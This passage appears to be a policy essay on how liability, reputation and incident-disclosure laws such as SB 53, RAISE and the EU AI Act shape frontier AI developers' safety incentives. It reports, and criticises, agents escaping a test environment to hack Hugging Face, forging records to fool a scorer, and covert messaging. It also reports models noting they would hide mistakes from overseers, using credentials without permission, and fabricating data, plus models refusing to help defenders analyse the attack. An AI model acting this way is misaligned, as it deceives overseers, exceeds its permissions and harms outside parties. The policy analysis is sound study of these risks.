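Trout thinks frontier developers face a similar problem, because one developer's catastrophe could turn the public against all of them and cut off investment for years. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is a start but is still very far from resembling INPO. He wants the compulsory insurance he favours to encourage developers to form a mutual, which they could do before any accident, rather than after one like the nuclear industry. Developers could vote for the mutual's board, and the mutual could inspect its members and set terms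 for them, with protection from competition law on safety matters.

AI developers have less reason to cooperate than nuclear operators had. In 1979, most US electricity companies sold power in protected local markets, so they could share safety methods without losing customers to each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival could learn commercial secrets. A national scheme would also leave out foreign developers, whose accidents could still damage every developer's reputation.

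In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the law should require the others to pay the rest. Riskier developers would owe more, and a formula would estimate each one's risk from figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety tools and agreeing on audits.

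The incentive to monitor could be large. Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one of them has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe. Each of the other four could lose everything, so removing that risk would be worth up to $1 billion a year to each. If the catastrophe happened, the victims would still bear half of the damage, because the five companies together are worth only $5 trillion.

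A developer might take less care if its rivals had to pay for its accidents. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that rivals should pay only after the developer that caused the accident has run out of money. That developer would then lose as much as it does under ordinary liability, and its rivals would have a strong reason to restrain it. He would consider exceptions, for example if a developer's collapse might let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. The proposed formula seems a weaker safeguard because computing power and revenue measure a developer's size more than its care. Two developers of the same size might owe the same share even if only one were reckless.

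Shared liability also requires attribution, unlike shared blame. As Friedman acknowledges, rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first developer liable. If nobody could trace a pathogen to a particular model, there would be no judgment against any developer, and so no unpaid damages for rivals to share.

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that shared liability alone is not enough to make companies act before an accident. In 1975, Congress made plant operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after it happened. Trout notes that they founded no mutual and no effective inspection body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This evidence covers only four years, and operators may have had too little at stake, because the law then limited each payment to $5 million per reactor.

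### Why people relax after a near miss

The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse was not unusual. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people treat near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards, even when the odds have not changed. They asked people, including NASA staff, to rate a manager whose project succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed. The lucky manager was rated about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one who failed. This is a problem for reputation as a deterrent, because people did not hold the lucky manager's decisions against him.

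In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same information about failures and also told one group about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studies good outcomes that depended on chance, in settings such as hurricanes and oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. Interpretation depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, whose scores helped predict how people would react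 to a near-disaster.

The Hugging Face attack can be interpreted either way. It could be reassuring that the victim detected the agents and locked them out, but most of the agents had already stopped the day before, all at once, and according to 80,000 Hours nobody knows why. If the damage stayed small partly because of that unexplained stop, it would be unwise to count on the same outcome next time.

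These experiments mostly tested individuals making hypothetical choices, while companies have procedures meant to correct individual errors. But OpenAI's procedures did not stop it from resuming its hacking tests days after agents took over its software store.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern fears that the same thing happens to whole societies. His main example in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Its threats were so obviously empty that people found them funny. Microsoft patched it, and everyone got used to it. He argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event. Because a warning shot by definition does little harm, anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug.

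### Would governments act on a warning?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superhuman AI, uses COVID-19 to test whether a disaster leads governments to prevent worse ones. He observes that the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments still had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He argues that a ban should have been easy because only a few researchers wanted the work to continue. He expects governments to do even worse with AI because it has huge commercial interests behind it and its danger is more abstract.

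Soares has some sympathy for the reply that advisers who understand the risk will be more senior by the next crisis, but he doubts that good advisers have much influence.

Other readers countered that governments reacted strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, repaired computers before the year 2000 and pay to track asteroids. One commenter suggested that governments are more likely to respond if the danger threatens decision-makers personally, the harm is sudden and a remedy is ready. Another quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI risks, who called COVID-19 just one example and pointed out that a government can be good at one thing and bad at another. A British reader had found it fairly easy to influence pandemic policy. A defender of Soares replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

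The political scientist Thomas Birkland's work suggests why the examples differ. In a 1998 paper, he found that a disaster's effect on politics depends on the type of event and on the groups already working on the problem. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers ready to press for reforms. Hurricanes had no comparable group and drew less lasting attention to prevention.

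Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a similar argument about AI in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand hospital patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has moved on. She thinks an event can work as a warning only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and get from it some idea of what to do next.

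Even a strong response may not make anyone safer. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in 1957, the United States sped up its own research. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that Congress passed a major education law within a year and that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. A government frightened by AI hacking might likewise respond by improving its own ability to hack.

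### What people concluded after July 2026

The Hugging Face attack met Elmore's second condition fairly well, because the public learned within five days that OpenAI's agents were responsible. But people still disagreed about what the attack meant. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treats it as an urgent warning to regulators, and describes the hostility this view met on social media. In October, Higgins's *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) called the panic overblown and argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, and that credulous journalists had helped the company present this failure as proof of the agents' power.

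Higgins and the people he criticises mostly disagree about whether small and large failures share a cause. If the attack happened because one test was badly built, better engineering will fix the problem, and we can learn little about catastrophes from the attack. But if companies' training leads agents to pursue success against their developers' wishes, it could also cause larger failures. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), supports parts of both views. It mentions reduced safeguards and flaws in shared infrastructure, but also describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

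Soares took the second view. Dagens PS's Swedish report *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren* quotes him as saying that the AI in a sense knew its creators had not intended this and didn't care. According to Alexander, he also considered the response too little and too late.

The response was larger than Alexander's 2022 essay would lead one to expect. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development deliberately. Alexander was delighted. In the discussion of his essay, a reader had cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Some of this response might have happened without the attack, since many signatories had worried about AI for years.

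Politicians reacted too. *The Hugging Face Incident* (Alexander, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress within days. One would require AI developers to report critical incidents and undergo audits, and the other would require them to be able to shut down their systems quickly. Alexander warns that it may be too soon to credit the attack for either. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and cited the attack as a reason. But none of the responses that 80,000 Hours lists through mid-September was a new binding rule.

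Many people drew a narrower lesson about cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) urges defenders and policymakers to protect hospitals, banks and utilities, and the British government advised organisations to strengthen their defences. More than 100 companies signed a pledge to work together against AI-driven attacks. Better defences would help in a large cyberattack, whoever started it, and might slow an escaped AI system, but they would not make developers more careful about what they train.

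The attack also seems to have had a mixed effect on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to control the pace of development. But in the same week that Axios published its warning, he was in Washington to argue for the quick release of his company's latest model.

According to *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, society was still mostly not waking up by September, but the swarm might yet be the jolt it needed. Three Mile Island took years to change the nuclear industry. AI developers may have less time, because their products change much faster than power plants.

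### Does the public blame a company or AI as a whole?

Whether OpenAI or the whole industry suffers for such accidents depends partly on whom the public blames. The available polls mostly measure opinions of AI in general. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% in 2023. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20%. A September YouGov poll cited by 80,000 Hours found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

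The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. The second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced its part in the attack, so respondents did not yet know whom to blame. About 68% already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security. Demand for regulation and general views of AI had not changed significantly since the spring.

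However, the share of respondents who opposed having a new data centre built in their area rose from 49% in the spring to 61% by summer. Their reasons may have had little to do with safety, since many also expected AI to raise household bills. But local opposition shows how the public could penalise the whole industry without blaming any one company. If towns refuse data centres, a careful developer will find it as hard to build one as a careless developer does.

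OpenAI's choice of words may also have influenced whom people blamed. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* includes the criticism that saying a model went rogue shifts responsibility from the company to the model. If people think an AI system acted on its own, they may fear all such systems and forget to ask who built and tested this one.

Pollsters could ask about each developer by name and compare the change in trust in OpenAI with the change in trust in its rivals. The clearest comparison would use answers from 21 to 30 July, because Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had intruded on real companies during tests.

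## Whether disclosure rules can give reputation the facts it needs

Hugging Face could disclose the July attack because it had found the attackers in its own systems. For most AI incidents, the public depends on the developer to disclose what happened, and the developer may prefer to say nothing. Three US states and the European Union now have laws that require the largest developers to report serious incidents, but the reports go to officials, so customers may never learn of incidents that would have led them to leave.

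### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois came third with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that all three laws share a basic design.

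The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they define the "critical safety incident" that a developer has to report in nearly the same words. The definition, as it stands in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
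- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. "Catastrophic" means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

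The EU's AI Act places similar duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties.

The table draws on the legal texts, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in the version the state Senate passed. For the Illinois fines, it relies on Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a news report on the bill.

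| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major security breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
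| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees of incidents | Anonymised, combined information, yearly from 2027 | The same, yearly from 2028 | The same, yearly from 2029 | No routine publication |
| Whether the public learns the company's name | No | No | Not from incident reports, though yearly audit reports are public | No |
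| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is more |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 reports are confidential. The law exempts them from California's public records act, on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Each year the state will send the governor and the legislature a report that anonymises and combines the incidents. Officials may learn a lot from these reports, but they give customers no reason to prefer one developer to another.

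The states may also have to publish very little to keep companies anonymous. Only a handful of companies are large enough to be subject to the full set of duties, so a detailed account of an incident would often identify the company involved.

A developer could still lose business indirectly because of a confidential report. California's officials may pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, both of which buy AI systems. If the attorney general sues a developer for failing to report, the lawsuit is public and names the company.

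Lawmakers in California and New York considered stronger rules than they enacted. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. The California Legislature (2025) also cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's final law also dropped outside audits and lowered the proposed fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

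### Whether the July attack would count

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but its wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Some agents forged records of their actions. OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool a scoring system and that this did not show an increased risk of catastrophe. California could answer that the same agents had escaped a closed test environment and attacked a real company.

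A break-in without deception would not meet the definition unless it hurt someone or did enormous damage. The state laws therefore require reports mainly after the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Small accidents and near misses, which could warn customers earlier, mostly go unreported.

The European rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that agents filling a disused German wiki with messages didn't fit cleanly into either category. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing.

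SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victims either, although other laws might, for example if the agents took personal data. A developer that tells only an emergency office leaves out the people most likely to make the facts public, since victims have strong reasons to find out what happened and can talk to the press.

### Employees who speak up

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

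If the company punishes such an employee, the employee only has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

But the chapter doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and employees' reports to the state are confidential too. A warning from inside a company can therefore start an investigation without any customer hearing of it. The EU's general whistleblower rules do protect people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger duties on internal reporting among the features that set Illinois apart.

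California's rules may do more good inside the company. A large developer must give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously, update them every month, and brief its directors and senior officers at least every quarter. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board when they dealt with July's outage, and they might have learned of it through this kind of channel. But a quarterly briefing could easily have come too late, because the attack happened only two weeks after the decision to let the test continue.

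### What OpenAI chose to disclose

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing some of the incidents that the laws leave out. Forlini (2026) describes its first six reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

Two cases involve notes that models wrote to themselves during training. An unreleased version of Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, wrote 27 times that it should disregard its normal constraints and feel no duty to be subservient. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, wrote notes about hiding mistakes from the person overseeing it, including the instruction "Be transparent only if asked".

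Two more reports concern invented evidence. In one, a model could not find some earnings figures for a California county, so it used exposed login details without permission to keep looking, still did not find the figures, and made them up. In the other, a model had worked out an answer itself but had no web page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. In one of the last two reports, agents used a software store as a message board. In the other, agents told to work only with local files shared them through public websites.

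These reports name the company and describe behaviour that outsiders could hardly have seen most of. But a customer can't use them to tell whether OpenAI's models behave better or worse than a rival's. OpenAI counted 27 rebellious notes, which is hard to interpret without the number of training sessions, and it didn't count how often the other models hid mistakes or invented sources.

The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which incidents to publish. In its announcement, which Forlini quotes, OpenAI says the industry has no explicit standards for such disclosures and describes its own earlier ones as ad hoc.

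When an AI company publishes no incidents, customers can't tell whether it had none, hid them or never looked. That uncertainty limits a result that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981: if buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, every seller except the worst has a reason to speak. The result holds only if buyers know that the seller has something to disclose.

### What happened when other industries had to publish

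The best-known test of forced disclosure is the US Toxics Release Inventory. After the Bhopal disaster, Congress required factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, and the government published the figures for each named plant. In a 1995 paper, James Hamilton studied the first figures, published in June 1989. The 436 publicly traded companies in his sample lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication, and journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

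In a 1997 paper, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. We would expect this if reputation deterred pollution, even though most of the people breathing the pollution were not customers. However, investors may instead have expected tougher regulation or larger clean-up bills, which would fit the finding in earlier sections that polluters lose little beyond their legal costs. Factories also estimated their own emissions, and Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found in 2006 that the large cuts companies reported did not always show up in data from government air monitors.

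Data-breach laws require a company to tell people when it loses their data. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. They compared reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009 across US states, which adopted the laws at different times. Companies may have improved their security to avoid the embarrassment of notifying customers, or notified customers may have protected their accounts sooner. Only the first explanation is deterrence, but both require companies to tell the victims.

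Restaurant hygiene grades, long the most encouraging example of disclosure, may have changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but there is no longer good evidence that they prevented illness. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade to display at the door. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the fall in admissions with better data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, and that admissions fell as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

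Companies may respond to disclosure rules by improving their records in harmful ways, as surgeons did when they were given report cards. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In a 2003 paper, David Dranove and three co-authors compared elderly patients in these states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They found that surgeons in the two states began operating on healthier patients. The adjustments missed some of what surgeons could see, so turning away a very sick patient improved a surgeon's record. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall the report cards raised costs and led to worse health, especially for the sickest.

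AI developers also choose whom to serve. Commercial models, for example, refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack. If developers had to publish every case in which someone misused a model for hacking, they might refuse to help more of the people who defend computer systems. The developers' public records would improve, but hospitals would be easier to attack because their defenders would have less help.

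The four cases suggest that published figures can change what companies do when they identify each company and let outsiders compare them. Safety reports under the new laws identify the developer, but they are hard to compare because each developer chooses and runs most of its own tests. Illinois goes a little further by requiring machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

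### When hiding an incident pays

Suppose that announcing an incident costs a developer R in lost business. If the developer keeps quiet, outsiders discover the incident anyway with probability u, and it then loses R plus an extra amount S for having hidden it. Keeping quiet costs u(R + S) on average, so announcing the incident pays only if

u(R + S) > R

If outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering a hidden incident (u), the extra punishment for hiding it (S) has to be more than three times what the incident would cost the developer (R). For an incident that would cost $200 million, as in the first section's scandal, S has to exceed $600 million. If outsiders would discover only one incident in ten, S has to be more than nine times R.

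Punishing disclosure harshly can therefore backfire. If customers react twice as strongly to an announced incident, R rises to $400 million, and S has to exceed $1.2 billion for developers to still have reason to announce. Unless people also become much angrier about cover-ups, developers will announce fewer incidents.

A developer that can hide incidents also has less reason to prevent them. Suppose S is only $300 million. Keeping quiet then costs the developer $125 million on average, compared with $200 million for announcing the incident, so it keeps quiet. Its incentive to prevent an incident is therefore based on a loss of $125 million instead of $200 million.

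Customers could get better results by punishing a developer less for incidents it discloses. If disclosing an incident cost the developer $120 million, $5 million less than it would expect to lose by keeping quiet, it would disclose. It would still have almost as much reason to prevent incidents, and the public would hear about every one it found. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that regulators can do the same with fines, by charging those who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet.

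A regulator can write such a discount into its rules, but a developer can't count on customers to apply one, because each customer decides independently. The laws also do little to raise S. A developer that reports an incident to the state when required can keep it from the public without being fined, so the punishment for silence comes mostly from bad press and lost trust. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies about an incident takes a bigger legal risk than one that stays silent.

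The calculation changes when the report is confidential. Suppose such a report costs the developer C, counting staff time, official scrutiny and the risk of a leak. Outsiders may still discover the incident, and the developer then loses R whether or not it told the officials. Its decision therefore depends on F, the fine and other consequences of failing to report. If failures to report come to light with the same probability u, reporting pays if

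u × F > C

With SB 53's highest fine for one violation and a 25% chance of discovery, reporting is worthwhile only if it costs less than $250,000. A developer that fears a long investigation might well expect it to cost more. The EU could fine a company with yearly sales of €20 billion up to €600 million, so at the same 25% chance of discovery, reporting would be worthwhile even if it cost nearly €150 million. A public lawsuit would raise F in either place.

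### A company that never looks

The calculation assumes that the developer knows about the incident. A developer that never searches its records knows of no incident to hide, so outsiders can't accuse it of a cover-up. In the earlier example, the incident would cost $200 million and had a 25% chance of discovery. If customers' anger about cover-ups raises S to $800 million, announcing the incident costs $200 million and hiding it costs an average of $250 million. A developer that never looked loses an average of only $50 million.

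Heavier punishment for cover-ups leads developers to disclose what they know, but it also gives them a reason to find out less.

A developer that misses a small failure can't fix what caused it, and the same cause may lead to later accidents. In the example, searching the records pays only if the accidents it prevents would have cost the developer more than $150 million plus the cost of the search. Some developers would expect to save that much, but those that wouldn't are probably the ones whose records most need searching.

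The deadlines in the state laws don't require developers to look for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when the developer decides that one has occurred or learns enough to have reason to believe so. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they approach identifying incidents, but it sets no minimum period for keeping agents' logs and no schedule for searching them. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since companies must track and document serious incidents.

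A stricter rule would set how long a developer must keep its agents' logs and how often it must search them. Officials could enforce it without waiting for an accident, because it is much easier to notice that logs are missing than to discover a hidden incident. They could also plant harmless activity that looks suspicious and check whether the developer's searches find it. Complying would be expensive, as OpenAI's review of its old logs shows, but searching records as they arrive should cost less than going through 50 petabytes after a scandal.

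### The bargain in aviation

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned other airlines.

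The US aviation regulator then set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator generally doesn't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

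The system has since received well over a million reports. In terms of the earlier calculation, it leaves people with very little to lose by reporting and adds a reward. The drawback is that passengers can't use the reports to avoid a careless airline. The reports also can't show how often a type of mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots didn't report it.

Aviation gives up punishment only for near misses. Official investigators publish full accident reports that name the airline, the aircraft and often the cause, so an accident can still damage an airline's reputation. AI law could make the same distinction. Developers would report near misses in confidence to a body that shares the lessons with their rivals, and the public would learn the name of any developer whose system harmed an outsider.

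The state laws require few near misses to be reported, and they keep reports of serious harm confidential. Serious harm will often become public in other ways, but that can take months, as it did with the agent break-ins of 2026.

Aviation's confidential reporting would be hard to copy in AI. A pilot who reports a mistake is one of many thousands and can stay anonymous, whereas an AI developer's rivals could probably recognise it from a description of its models. Customers can also learn more from near misses in AI than in aviation. Airlines have enough flights for passengers to judge them partly on their accident records, but customers can learn almost nothing about an AI developer from ten years without a catastrophe. If all of a developer's near misses are confidential, the public loses some of the best evidence of how careful it is.

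Whether near-miss reports should be confidential may depend on whether outsiders would have discovered the near miss anyway. If agents leave traces on public websites, confidentiality protects the developer and gives officials little information they couldn't have found themselves. But the public would probably not learn of misbehaviour recorded only in a developer's own logs without the developer's help, so in that case even a confidential report gives officials useful new information.

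### Rules that reveal a risk before the harm

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, but other parts of the new laws could reveal carelessness earlier. When a large developer releases a frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois require the same. These documents name the developer, so customers can act on them before anyone gets hurt.

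But they cover only models that the developer makes available to others. For models it uses only internally, a developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months, and the public doesn't see it. The research model behind much of the Hugging Face attack was used only internally. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe and justify each cut as far as they can without revealing what they removed.

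Large developers also have to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes a section on reporting incidents to outside bodies. SB 53 (text in AGORA) is the model for the other two states' laws, and all three states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The threat of a fine makes a public promise more believable, but also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep it vague.

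Illinois has the strongest rule for revealing risk early. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

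In the first section's example, a 10% yearly chance of exposure gave a developer an incentive of $500 million a year to take an important precaution. If yearly audits raised that chance to 30%, the incentive would rise to $1.5 billion a year.

The gain depends on whether the auditor will report bad news. Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to report favorably. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, they randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team check some of their readings. Their 2013 paper reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to claim falsely that a reading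 met the legal limit. The factories they inspected also reduced their pollution.

Illinois could assign auditors in the same way, although far fewer people are qualified to audit a frontier developer than to measure smoke from a chimney. Another weakness is that auditors check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, which largely means publishing a framework and following it. A developer that promised little and kept its word could therefore get a better report than one that made ambitious promises and had to disclose a few lapses. Most customers won't read the promises along with the audits, which they would need to do to compare developers fairly.
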